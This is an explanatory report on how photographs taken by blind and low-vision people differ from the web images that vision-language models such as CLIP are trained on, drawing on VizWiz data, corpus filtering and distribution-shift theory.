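# Distribution shift between web training images and photographs taken by blind people

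## Background: photographs as questions, and what a shift in data does to a model

Blind and low-vision (BLV) people often photograph an object to find out what it is. Low vision means sight that glasses cannot correct enough for everyday visual tasks. A common case is a tin of food. Tins of the same size feel alike, so the person photographs one and asks an app what is in it. If the picture is blurred and half the label is outside the frame, a sighted person may still make out enough of the design to name the food. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) includes a blurred photograph of a tin of Campbell's Chunky Chicken Corn Chowder. Sighted people can recognise the product, but none of the four AI models tested named it fully and accurately.

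Those four are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and output either text or a measure of how well the two match. VLMs learn mostly from images that people chose to publish on the web, and these are seldom blurred pictures that cut off part of an object, such as a tin. This kind of difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift.

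### From crowdworkers to AI

At first, people answered the questions that blind users asked about their photographs. *VizWiz* (Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, 2010) describes an iPhone app that let a blind user take a picture and speak a question about it. The app sent both to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. One participant photographed a tin and asked, "Can you please tell me what this can is?" The first answer, "chickpeas", arrived after three minutes, and "beans" and "Goya Beans" followed some minutes later. All three can be correct, but only the first is specific enough to be much use for cooking. Another participant, who wanted to know what drink a can held, heard "Energy", then "no can in the picture", then "energy drink".

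In that trial, 11 blind people asked 82 questions over about a week. The photographs contained the answers to 55 of them. Seventeen pictures were too blurry and nine were too dark. The first reply took 133 seconds on average and was correct in 71 cases. Bigham and colleagues also counted a reply as correct if it accurately explained why the question could not be answered from the photograph. The sample was small, but thousands more users later sent in pictures, which became the VizWiz datasets that much of the research relies on.

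The next services used live video. Be My Eyes, an app launched in 2015, connects BLV people with sighted volunteers by video call, and Aira, a paid service, connects them with trained staff. Be My Eyes (2026) reported more than one million BLV users and over ten million volunteers in March 2026.

Software took over part of the work in the same years. Microsoft's *Seeing AI*, a free app, reads text aloud, describes photographs and identifies products. Early versions of such tools gave only a description. Be My Eyes says that it launched Be My AI, which uses a VLM instead of a volunteer to answer questions, in March 2023, and that the service was answering over 30,000 questions a day by that October. General chatbots such as ChatGPT also accept photographs. Users can ask these newer tools follow-up questions. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez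 Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 BLV people an app of this type for two weeks. Participants asked follow-up questions in 375 of 551 recorded uses, typically when they wanted a detail that did not stand out in the picture or a label read word for word.

The most recent figures on use come from a 2025 American Foundation for the Blind survey of US adults, in which 79% of the BLV participants used AI to describe images or read text (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026, *Innovation for Access*). Of these users, 51% did so at least once a day and 76% used it to learn details of objects, "such as what is in a can". A fifth (21%) said that a mistake by the AI had hurt them. A survey about AI may attract people who already use it, so the share of users among all BLV people could be lower. Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 BLV users of AI tools and found that half still turned to a remote sighted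 person at least weekly to identify products.

### How a model learns from captioned images

The simplest example of how a VLM gets its knowledge is CLIP, a family of models that learn to place an image and its caption close together in one vector space. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, drawn largely from English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs for each query. An object could therefore enter the training set only if someone had published a picture of it with matching text.

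The model has two encoders. One turns a picture into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. At each step of training the model receives a batch of *N* pairs (32,768 in the original) and compares every image with every caption. Training adjusts both encoders so that the *N* true pairs come out similar and the *N*² − *N* false ones dissimilar. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write out the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can:

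$$
-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_j\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}\right)
$$

Here **x**ᵢ is the vector of image *i* and **y**ᵢ that of its caption, both scaled to length 1, so that their product is the cosine. The number *t*, which the model also learns, controls how sharply a difference in similarity counts. The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image *i* out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability of the right image for caption *i*. The loss shrinks as both approach 1. (Zhai and colleagues' own variant, SigLIP, drops the comparison across the batch and treats each pairing as a separate yes-or-no decision.)

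The formula has no term for what a person might want to know about a picture. Training favours whatever helps to tell the captions in a batch apart. If most captions of soup tins read "canned soup", separating chowder from minestrone does little to help with this.

Once trained, CLIP can classify images without training examples of the labels, which is called zero-shot classification. Someone lists the possible labels and puts each into a phrase such as "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder turns the phrases into vectors, the image encoder does the same with the picture, and CLIP chooses the label whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. As an invented example, suppose a photographed tin has a similarity of 0.27 with the phrase for tomato soup, 0.25 with the one for chicken soup and 0.20 with the one for dog food. With *t* at 100, the ceiling that Radford and colleagues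 set, the exponentials above turn these into probabilities of 88%, 12% and under 0.1%. The top two similarities differ by only 0.02, so a little blur could reverse their order. A crowdworker can type "I can't tell", but a plain zero-shot classifier picks a label from its list even when the photograph shows only a thumb, because the probabilities always add up to 1.

The wording of the labels also matters. Radford and colleagues noticed that captions in their training data were rarely a single word, and that adding just "A photo of a" before each label raised accuracy by 1.3% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. This mismatch between labels and captions is a small distribution shift in the text, and it is easy to repair.

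The assistants that BLV people now use answer in sentences, but many still use an image encoder that passes its output to a language model. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, point out that the encoder determines which visual information reaches the language model. Some recent models, such as Google's Gemma 4 12B, have no separate encoder. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, trained small models with and without an encoder and found that it helped mainly with reading text. For digits in answers about documents, adding the image raised accuracy from 62% to 90% when the model had a pretrained encoder, but by only two or three points when it had none. Large encoder-free models do acquire much of this ability, which matters for identifying a tin because its contents are usually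 printed on the outside.

### Three ways the data can shift

Write *x* for the input, here a photograph with any question that comes with it, and *y* for the right answer. Training examples follow a probability distribution *p*(*x*, *y*), and the examples a model meets in use follow another, *q*(*x*, *y*). In the most general sense, as Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, puts it, distribution shift is just the case where *q* differs from *p*. If ℓ(*x*, *y*) is the loss of a model on one example, its expected loss under each distribution is

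$$
R_p=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[\ell(x,y)],\qquad R_q=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\,[\ell(x,y)].
$$

If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, *R*ₚ is the error rate on data like the training data and *R*_q is the error rate in use. Training lowers the average loss on a finite sample from *p*, which tends to keep *R*ₚ low if there are enough examples. It does not guarantee a low *R*_q unless *q* resembles *p* in some useful way. In Michel's extreme case, a task has two possible answers, and the inputs stay the same while the right answers swap, so the better a model learned the original answers, the worse it does in use.

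CLIP doesn't quite fit this scheme, because its *y* is a caption in training but the name of a thing in use. Researchers get around this by using the same task and scoring method on two sets of test images. Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP this way in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, and found that accuracy was on average 15 percentage points lower on BLV users' images than on web images.

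A gap like that can have several causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. In covariate shift, the distribution of images changes but the right answer for any given image stays the same, so *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*|*x*) becomes *q*(*x*)*p*(*y*|*x*). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns to recognize cats and dogs from photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The blurred, half-framed tin is similar, because it is still chowder but pictures like it were rare in training. Training on more of them might help, up to a point. Where the blur has removed every trace of the variety, *p*(*y*|*x*) is spread over several soups, and even a perfect model would have to guess or decline to answer. Part of any rise in error therefore comes from information missing from the photograph, which no amount of training can restore.

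Label shift is a change in how often each answer occurs, while the images associated with each answer look the same as before, so *p*(*x*|*y*)*p*(*y*) becomes *p*(*x*|*y*)*q*(*y*). For example, someone sorting a cupboard photographs many soup tins, while a web collection may hold far more drink cans. Suppose a drink can and a soup tin are equally likely to produce a certain picture of a bare metal cylinder. If drink cans outnumber soup tins nine to one in training, Bayes' rule makes "drink" the best guess, with a probability of 90%. If seven in ten of the user's cylinders hold soup, the best guess is "soup", at 70%, and a model that still answers "drink" will usually be wrong. The example also shows that covariate shift and label shift are competing assumptions about what stays fixed, since *p*(*y*|*x*) has changed here even though *p*(*x*|*y*) has not.

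Under concept shift, the same picture calls for a different answer, so *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*|*x*) becomes *p*(*x*)*q*(*y*|*x*). "A can on a table" would pass as a caption on a website, but it doesn't help a person who already has the can in hand and wants to know the variety of soup, and perhaps the cooking time. Michel traces shifts of this kind to context missing from the data, such as when two translators have learned different conventions. The user's question supplies some of that context, but not always enough. Bigham and colleagues describe a person who might ask about one soup tin after another until the answer is "tomato". This is slow even if every description is flawless, and a sharper photograph would not help, because the person needs to know where the tomato soup is.

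Real photographs combine these shifts. The photograph of the tin is blurred, the tin is an object that may appear less often on the web, and its owner wants a detail that captions tend to omit. A single accuracy figure does not measure how much each shift contributes to a model's errors.

### What an average hides

A single accuracy figure can also hide a problem. Test data usually mix several groups, and overall accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the data. As a made-up example, suppose someone tests two models on a collection in which one in twenty photographs comes from a BLV person.

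| | Share of test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs by sighted people | 95% | 90% | 92% |
| Photographs by BLV people | 5% | 60% | 50% |
| All photographs | 100% | 88.5% | 89.9% |

Anyone who reads only the bottom row will choose model B. In an app for BLV people, however, the weights change from 95 and 5 to 0 and 100, and B answers 50% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% for A. Michel calls such a change in the mix of groups sub-population shift. The accuracy gap is the difference in percentage points between a model's accuracy on two sets of images. It is 30 points for A and 42 for B, and neither figure can be calculated from the overall score.

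Massiceti and colleagues call it a quality-of-service harm when an application underperforms or fails for a particular group of users, and they say the way to detect it is to report results separately for each group. Deciding how finely to divide the groups is harder. Model A's 60% could itself be an average of 80% on sharp photographs and 40% on blurred ones, in equal numbers, and a user whose photographs are mostly blurred would get close to 40%.

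## How blind people's photographs differ from web images

Much of what researchers know about BLV people's photographs comes from one app, VizWiz, which its makers released to the public in May 2011 after the 2010 trial. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *VizWiz Grand Challenge* that 11,045 people used it over four years to send 72,205 photographs with spoken questions. The team built the VizWiz-VQA (visual question answering) dataset from the 48,169 questions whose askers had agreed to share them. They removed recordings of fewer than two words and anything that might identify a person, then collected ten answers from US crowdworkers for each of 31,173 questions.

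Two later projects added labels to 39,181 VizWiz photographs, 16% of which had come without a question. *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (Gurari, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) added five captions per photograph, which make up VizWiz-Captions. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (Chiu, Zhao and Gurari, 2020) labelled the photographs' quality problems.

### Flaws in the picture

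Chiu and colleagues showed each photograph to five crowdworkers. Each worker either described the photograph in one sentence or reported that its quality was too poor to recognise the content. They then ticked any flaws from a list. A label counted if at least two workers chose it. By that rule, 14.8% of the photographs were unrecognisable.

| Flaw | What the workers looked for | Share of all photographs | Share of these that were unrecognisable |
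|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Part of a necessary item is missing | 55.6% | 19% |
| Blur | The picture is blurry | 41.0% | 26% |
| Rotation | The picture needs turning | 17.5% | 8.3% |
| Too dark | The picture is too dark | 5.6% | just over 40% |
| Too bright | The picture is too bright | 5.3% | just over 40% |
| Obstruction | A finger or other object is in the way | 3.6% | just over 40% |
| No flaws | Nothing is wrong | 48.4% | 3.9% |

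The 19% and 26% in the last column are calculated from other figures in the paper. For example, 71.0% of the unrecognisable photographs were blurred, so the share of blurred photographs that were unrecognisable is 0.710 × 0.148 / 0.410, or about 26%. Photographs with obstruction or bad lighting are unrecognisable more often than blurred ones, but they are rare.

A photograph needed only two votes to receive a label, so it could be labeled both badly framed and free of flaws. Chiu and colleagues counted every photograph without a "no flaws" label as flawed, which gave 51.6%. That figure is a little low, because framing flaws alone affected 55.6% of the photographs.

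Framing goes wrong because a person who can't see the screen has to judge by feel where the camera is pointing and how much fits in the picture. If the phone is too close to a tin, the edges of the label are cut off. It is also hard to tell by touch which side of a tin carries the name, and one photograph can't show every side. Bad framing removes information, such as half a logo or the cooking time, but doesn't blur the rest.

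Blur comes from moving the phone during the exposure or holding an object closer than the camera can focus. A sighted photographer would usually notice and try again. Blur removes fine detail first, so a label's colour may still be recognisable when its small print is not. *Grounding Answers for Visual Questions Asked by Visually Impaired People* (2022) found that questions about text tend to depend on a smaller part of the picture than questions about colour. A blurred photograph can therefore be good enough to identify the colour of a packet but not to read the cooking time.

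Rotation is common for a similar reason to bad framing, because a box feels much the same upright or on its side. But rotation doesn't remove anything from the picture. The workers could recognise most rotated photographs, probably partly because they had a button for turning the image.

Chiu and colleagues noticed that some photographs taken by blind people were labelled both "too dark" and "too bright". Only 0.53% had both labels, but the figure would be about 0.3% if the two flaws were unrelated. Their explanation is that someone with no light perception may not know that a room is dark, and the phone may then switch on its flash automatically, which leaves a bright spot in dark surroundings.

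Flaws often occur together. The shares in the table add up to about 1.3 flaws per photograph. To measure how strongly one flaw, *A*, goes with another, *B*, Chiu and colleagues used an index:

$$
I(A,B)=\frac{P(B\mid A)-P(B\mid \bar{A})}{P(B)}
$$

Here *P*(*B*|*A*) is the share of photographs with flaw *A* that also have flaw *B*, and *P*(*B*|*Ā*) is the share of photographs without flaw *A* that have flaw *B*. The index is zero if the flaws are unrelated and positive if *B* is more common where *A* is present. It was positive for almost every pair. The paper treats the index as a measure of causality, but it can only show association, some of which could come from workers ticking several boxes whenever a picture looks bad. The overlap also makes it harder to measure how blur alone affects a model, since many blurred photographs have other flaws too.

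The number of photographs counted as unrecognisable depends heavily on how many workers must agree. Gurari and colleagues report that, in VizWiz-Captions, at least one of the five workers found the picture unrecognisable in 31.5% of cases, at least two in 14.8%, at least three in 8.9%, and all five in 2.2%. A new set of photographs could look much better or worse than VizWiz only because it used a different voting rule, so the individual votes are worth keeping.

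Existing software is a poor substitute for the labellers. Chiu and colleagues tested five programs that score image quality, and none could separate the recognisable photographs from the unrecognisable ones. Some had been trained on good pictures with artificial distortions. A model the researchers trained on their own labels did better, detecting 80% of the blurred photographs and 82% of the badly framed ones, but only 40% of those with an obstruction.

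### What the photographs show

Even a sharp, well-framed VizWiz photograph tends to show different things from a picture on the web. VizWiz is usually compared with MS-COCO, a collection of photographs that researchers gathered through Google, Bing and Flickr. They looked for complex scenes containing at least one of 80 common objects that a four-year-old could easily recognise. MS-COCO is much smaller and more carefully chosen than the web corpora that VLMs learn from, so it represents them only roughly.

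Gurari and colleagues compared the 3,000 most common words in the captions of VizWiz-Captions and MS-COCO. The two lists shared 54.4% of their words, but the overlap was only 45.1% for nouns and 31.6% for adjectives. Popular nouns missing from MS-COCO included "expiration", "captcha", "thermostat", "password" and "currency", most of which relate to reading something. Crowdworkers judged by majority vote that 63% of the VizWiz photographs contained text.

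Captions mention people in 27.6% of the photographs. Gurari and colleagues suspect that these photographs often show only hands or legs, or people printed on magazines and boxes. The dataset's makers removed pictures with faces to protect privacy, and the figure would otherwise be higher.

According to the same paper, VizWiz-Captions covers only 11% of MS-COCO's object categories and 1% of ImageNet's. Eleven per cent of MS-COCO's 80 categories is about nine, which is also the number of categories MS-COCO and ImageNet share. But the paper's sample captions mention more than nine MS-COCO objects, including cars, bowls, backpacks and umbrellas, so the real overlap with MS-COCO must be larger.

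The questions show more clearly what people want from the pictures. In *Vision Skills Needed to Answer Visual Questions*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers which skills were needed to answer 22,204 answerable VizWiz questions and 5,034 questions from VQA 2.0. Sighted crowdworkers had written the VQA 2.0 questions by looking at MS-COCO pictures and trying to stump "a smart robot".

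| Skill needed | VizWiz | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 93.3% | 97.9% |
| Reading text | 45.3% | 5.7% |
| Recognising colours | 22.1% | 16.7% |
| Counting | 1.5% | 16.6% |

The gap in counting may be somewhat exaggerated, because Zeng and colleagues sampled VQA 2.0 for a range of answer types, including numbers. The gap in reading is far too large for this sampling to explain. The kind of reading also differs, as the most frequent words in VizWiz questions that involve text include "box", "flavor" and "bottle", while in VQA 2.0 they include "time", "clock" and "sign".

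The share of questions that require reading depends on how they are counted. An earlier study of 1,000 questions from blind and low-vision users put each question in a single category and classed only 17% as requests to read. Under that scheme, "What is this?" would count as a request to identify something, even if the object is a tin of soup and someone has to read the label to answer. Zeng and colleagues found that 40.5% of the VizWiz questions needed both object recognition and reading. An audit that sorts questions only by their wording would miss many of these.

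### When the answer is not in the photograph

For 28.6% of the questions in VizWiz-VQA, at least half of the ten crowdworkers replied that the picture was unsuitable or didn't contain the answer. Chiu and colleagues found that only 30.2% of these unanswerable questions came with an unrecognisable photograph. In the other 70%, people could tell what the picture showed, but it didn't contain the information the user had asked for. For example, a photograph of a carton can be clear enough to identify the milk and still not show the expiry date.

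People could also answer 41.3% of the questions with an unrecognisable photograph, while the other 58.7% were unanswerable. Part of this must come from the voting rules, because a photograph counted as unrecognisable if two of five workers said it was, but a question counted as unanswerable only if half of the ten did. Some questions also need little visual detail. For example, a person can sometimes name the colour of a shirt from a photograph too blurred to show that it is a shirt.

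Medicine packets are a harder case, and a mistake with them can be dangerous. Davis, Xie and Gurari (2020) examined 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packaging in *Quality of images showing medication packaging from individuals with vision impairments*. They judged 46% to be legible, 40% to make clear what information the user wanted, and 40% to have little background clutter. Only 5%, or about 13 photographs, contained enough information to answer the user definitively. Even if all 13 were legible, about nine in ten of the legible photographs did not contain enough information. Sharper pictures would not be enough, because some photographs showed only part of the key information.

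*Challenges for Blind and Vision Impaired Users* (Davis, Xie and Gurari, 2019), an earlier report on the same photographs, put the share with complete information at 6% and agreement between the two coders at 85–95%. Agreement that high suggests that the categories were reasonably clear. However, 134 of the 265 photographs came without a question, so the researchers had to infer what the user needed to know in about half the cases. The 5% figure suggests that complete information was rare, but it isn't a precise rate.

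### How people ask

VizWiz users spoke their questions aloud, so many begin with "Hi", "Okay" or "Please". In Gurari and colleagues' analysis of VizWiz-VQA, 27.9% of questions started with an uncommon first word, compared with 13.4% in VQA 2.0. Some recordings started late and lost the beginning of the question, as in "oven set to thanks?", and others picked up talk unrelated to the picture. Crowdworkers transcribed the recordings and a spell-checker corrected the result, so the published text is tidier than the original speech.

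The median question is five words long, and about 26% of questions are some version of "What is this?". People who write questions while looking at a picture almost always reveal something about what is in it. For example, "Are these trains moving?", from VQA 2.0, reveals that the picture contains trains. A model trained on such questions has had many clues that "What is this?" does not provide.

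Blind and low-vision (BLV) people who have handled an object may know its size, shape and material, and often roughly what it is. One VizWiz user wanted the sell-by date of "this carton of milk". Another asked which of two bags would suit a gift, "The small one or the tall one?" Sighted question writers can also identify things by colour, and "red" and "white" are among the most frequent words in the VQA 2.0 questions that involve colour. In VizWiz, the colour is more often what the person is trying to find out. If sighted people write the labels for a new test set, it is worth checking whether they describe objects as the users would.

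Even a careful caption often omits the detail that a user wants. The crowdworkers who wrote VizWiz-Captions were told to describe whatever might matter to a blind person, but to summarise text rather than copy it all out. Gurari and colleagues searched each photograph's five captions for the most popular answer to the user's question and found it for 33% of the answerable questions. Exact matching misses answers that a caption only implies, but the figure was still 32% when one of the researchers checked 300 questions by hand. This looks like the concept shift described earlier, in which the same picture calls for a different answer. A model that captions photographs as well as these crowdworkers could still leave about two thirds of the answerable questions unanswered.

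### How well VizWiz represents photographs today

All these figures describe people who chose to use one app between about 2011 and 2015. Nobody checked that each user was blind, and Zeng and colleagues call it "the prevailing assumption" that they were. The questions printed in the papers are in English and the answers come from workers in the United States, although one user photographed a ten-euro note. An audit of photographs from India, for example, would have to examine packaging, scripts and languages from scratch.

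The privacy filter also changed the content of the dataset by removing photographs of prescriptions, financial statements, addressed mail and menus from local restaurants, which people may well want read to them. The experts who did the final check removed another 725 questions because a complex scene might contain hidden private details, and 578 because someone might recover such details by enhancing a poor picture. The public photographs may therefore be of slightly better quality than those that users sent.

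Phone cameras now focus faster and work better in dim rooms, which should make photographs less blurry and dark. Framing may have improved less, since the user still has to aim the camera.

In a two-week diary study in late 2024, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues judged that 77 of the 626 questions (12%) could not be answered from the picture, less than half the rate in VizWiz-VQA. Better photographs don't explain all of this difference. Participants were experienced users of apps that describe pictures, and they heard a description of each picture before asking anything, so they could fit their questions to what it showed. The 12% also excludes exchanges that ended before the user asked a question because the picture was poor.

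Text was still the most common subject, accounting for 156 of the 549 answerable questions (28%). Eight of the 20 participants photographed their computer screens when their screen readers failed. About a third of use took place outside people's living spaces, for instance at work, in airports and on public transport. Of the 551 diary entries, 91 (16.5%) contained medical details, financial information, faces or other sensitive material, the kind of material that had to be removed from VizWiz-VQA.

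Diary studies have their own bias, because participants may take photographs they don't need. *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024) describes an earlier diary study in which a significant number of entries came from participants testing the app on things they already knew. Photographs from an app's ordinary users would avoid that problem. If five people labelled a random sample of them by the VizWiz rules, that would show whether blur and bad framing are still as common as they were with early-2010s phones.

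## Why web corpora contain few such photographs

Someone who photographs a tin to find out what is in it has no reason to put the picture on a website. Web corpora are very large collections of images and text that software gathers from the internet to train VLMs. A photograph gets into one only if the photographer keeps it, someone publishes it with text attached, and the pair passes a series of automatic filters. The makers of public corpora have described their filters in detail, but nobody records the pictures that people delete or never publish. The effect of those earlier steps therefore has to be inferred, though the inference is fairly safe.

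### Before the filters

Sighted people tend to retake a blurred picture and publish the best of several. Shops and news sites often pay photographers to take good pictures. A blind person sends a photograph to an app to get an answer about it, and has little reason to keep it afterwards. Some of these pictures also show private details, which few people would want online.

Images must also come with text. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) drew its images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept only those with alt-text. This is the description in a page's code that screen readers read aloud, so web corpora depend on text that exists partly to help BLV people. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that 22.1% of home-page images on the million most popular websites had no alt-text, and 10.9% of those with alt-text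 had something uninformative, such as "blank". Many site owners also write alt-text mainly to rank higher in search engines. A shop therefore has good reason to label its picture of a tin "chicken corn chowder", while a snapshot of the same tin on a forum may have only a file name.

### What the filters remove

Schuhmann and colleagues first dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data, along with redundant images. Almost any phone photograph is larger than 5 KB, even a blurred one. They then used CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between each image and its text, and removed English pairs below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. This eliminated about 90% of 50 billion pairs and left 5.85 billion, of which the 2.32 billion in English form LAION-2B. The soup tin in the earlier invented example had a top similarity of 0.27, so it would have been removed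 under the English threshold.

For *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) gathered a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs and compared ways of filtering it. Their best filtered dataset, DataComp-1B, contains 1.4 billion pairs. Each pair needed an English caption of more than two words and a CLIP similarity in the top 30% of the pool. The image also had to belong to one of the clusters, out of 100,000, closest to ImageNet's training images. This filter would therefore remove a sharp picture of a Braille display unless it shared a cluster with something in ImageNet, perhaps a computer keyboard.

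It is harder to establish whether the similarity filter removes blurred photographs more often than sharp ones. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) reports that blurring paintings or lowering their resolution moved their CLIP vectors away from the originals, and that stronger changes moved them further. Blur may therefore make a photograph's vector less similar to its caption's. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) notes that the similarity score can be very high when words in the image repeat the caption. The name printed on a tin can thus raise a sharp photograph's score if the caption includes it, but blur can make the name unreadable. However, *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) found that adding random noise to a picture can raise its score from ViT-B/32, the CLIP version LAION used.

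Hong and colleagues came closest to a direct measurement in an audit that ran DataComp's similarity filter on 12.8 million pairs. Pictures from stock-photo sites passed most often, at a rate 20 percentage points above the next category of website. Platforms where users post their own material, such as Pinterest, were common sources but did not have high pass rates. The filter may favour professional pictures, but stock-photo sites also tend to have careful captions, which would raise their scores even if picture quality made no difference.

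Hong and colleagues compared websites, languages and groups of people, but not sharp and blurred pictures, so it is still an inference that the filter removes a larger share of blurred, rotated or badly cropped photographs. VizWiz-Captions has both captions and quality labels, so this could easily be tested by computing what share of its photographs score above 0.28 with and without each flaw. Even a small difference would matter. In the audit, pictures of faces that software classified as male outnumbered those it classified as female by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards, although their pass rate was only 3.8 percentage points higher.

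Some datasets also go through an aesthetic filter. LAION's predictor estimates how much people would like a picture on a scale from 1 to 10. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced about 60% of its training images to a photography contest website. In a small sample they scored, all 27 images rated 6.5 or higher showed landscapes, cities or people, while 20 of the 40 rated below 5.5 showed inanimate objects. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes the low-scoring images as unappealing, with too much text and little colour. A close-up of a medicine packet could easily fit both descriptions. Pictures may not score low just for being amateur, since the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) found that the same predictor rated casual snapshots too highly, though the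 report shows only two examples.

Neither LAION-2B nor DataComp-1B used an aesthetic filter, which is more common in datasets for image generators. But *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) describes a CLIP model trained on 107 million pairs from LAION-2B, chosen by first removing every image with detectable text and then selecting by similarity and aesthetic score. Because most VizWiz photographs contain text, the first step alone could exclude most of them.

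Curators sometimes correct flawed photographs as well as removing them. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) discarded the bottom half of its images by aesthetic score and corrected the rotation of the nearly 2% of Wikimedia Commons photographs whose files contained a rotation tag. Deduplication probably removes few unusual photographs, because stock pictures are more likely than personal snapshots to appear on many websites.

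The web does contain blurred pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of common distortions, such as blur and noise, and easily found examples. They argue that adding these distortions to test images therefore no longer creates a distribution shift for models trained on the web. But their examples don't show what share of the corpus is blurred. Searching by name may also turn up mostly deliberate effects, such as out-of-focus city lights, which teach a model little about what a blurred tin of chowder looks like.

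### What the captions mention

Objects are easier to count than flaws because captions name them. Massiceti and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp-1B to find out how often they mention disability objects, which assist blind people, such as guide canes and Braille displays. They searched for objects from ORBIT, a dataset of phone videos that BLV people made of their own belongings.

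Their software labelled the words of each caption by part of speech and picked out noun phrases, meaning a noun and any adjectives before it. It kept a phrase only if the noun was a physical object according to WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from general to specific. The researchers grouped similar ORBIT objects and gave each group two synonyms. Because the synonyms for disability objects appeared so rarely, the researchers expanded those groups to between 5 and 16 synonyms each. They then counted matches, including partial ones. For example, "cheap braille note taker" counted as a match for "braille note taker".

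| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B | DataComp-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of disability objects | 18,326 | 70,939 | 48,672 |
| Mentions of other objects | 425,046 | 1,550,043 | 1,126,356 |
| Ratio per synonym, other to disability | 16.8 | 15.6 | 16.5 |
| Ratio per word, colours to materials | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

The lists had 222 synonyms for disability objects and 312 for the others, so the ratio divides each count by the length of its list. For DataComp-1B this gives

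$$
\frac{1{,}126{,}356/312}{48{,}672/222}\approx\frac{3{,}610}{219}\approx 16.5.
$$

On average, then, a synonym for an ordinary object had 16.5 times as many mentions as one for a disability object. (For LAION-400M, the counts in the table also give 16.5, not the printed 16.8.)

The detailed counts in the supplement make this figure look much less reliable. About 95% of the disability mentions in DataComp-1B belong to the "glasses" group, whose synonyms include "glass" and "frame". Many of these must refer to drinking glasses and picture frames. Without that group, about 2,400 mentions remain and the ratio rises to roughly 300.

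But the published procedure's limit of one noun per phrase pushes the ratio up. It would split "guide cane" into "guide" and "cane" unless the software mistook the first word for an adjective. Most disability objects have names of two or more words. Everyday objects with two-word names are nearly absent too: Massiceti and colleagues list 50 mentions of guide canes in DataComp-1B, but only 17 of phone chargers and 5 of hand sanitisers. One-word names allow a fairer comparison. Inhalers have 315 mentions and magnifiers 362, compared with 375 for tambourines, 4,348 for kettles and toasters, and 30,334 for mugs and cups. Disability objects do seem rare in captions, but these counts can't measure how rare they are.

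The 50 mentions of guide canes probably don't correspond to 50 captions. "Man" appears as a phrase 8.5 million times in DataComp-1B, while cars and vehicles together have only 57,283 mentions. This gap would make sense if the researchers counted each distinct phrase once, however many captions contained it.

The same procedure found colour words about four times as often as material words, which matters because BLV people often describe objects by how they feel. In DataComp-1B, 20 colour words averaged about 58,300 mentions each, and 23 material words averaged about 15,400. This ratio may also be too high, because English often uses nouns for materials, as in "leather bag". The adjective "wooden" has 51,445 mentions, while "leather" has only 2,505.

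All these counts come from captions, so they can miss things that the images show. A caption may leave out a guide cane in a street scene, or mention a cup without saying that it is plastic. Captions still matter for zero-shot classification, since a model can hardly connect a cane with the words "guide cane" if the two never appear together.

### Would more web data help?

If guide canes are merely rare, a larger corpus will contain more of them. Whether this closes the gap depends on what the rest of the new data looks like. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, studied why CLIP copes better with unusual images than earlier models. Models trained on ImageNet typically lose 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of its test set, while CLIP loses 6. Accuracy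 on shifted images tends to rise with accuracy on standard ones, so the researchers measured effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what this trend predicts:

$$
\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).
$$

Here *f* is the model and *β* is the trend among ordinary ImageNet models. If the trend predicts 60% for a model that scores 66%, the model's effective robustness is 6 points.

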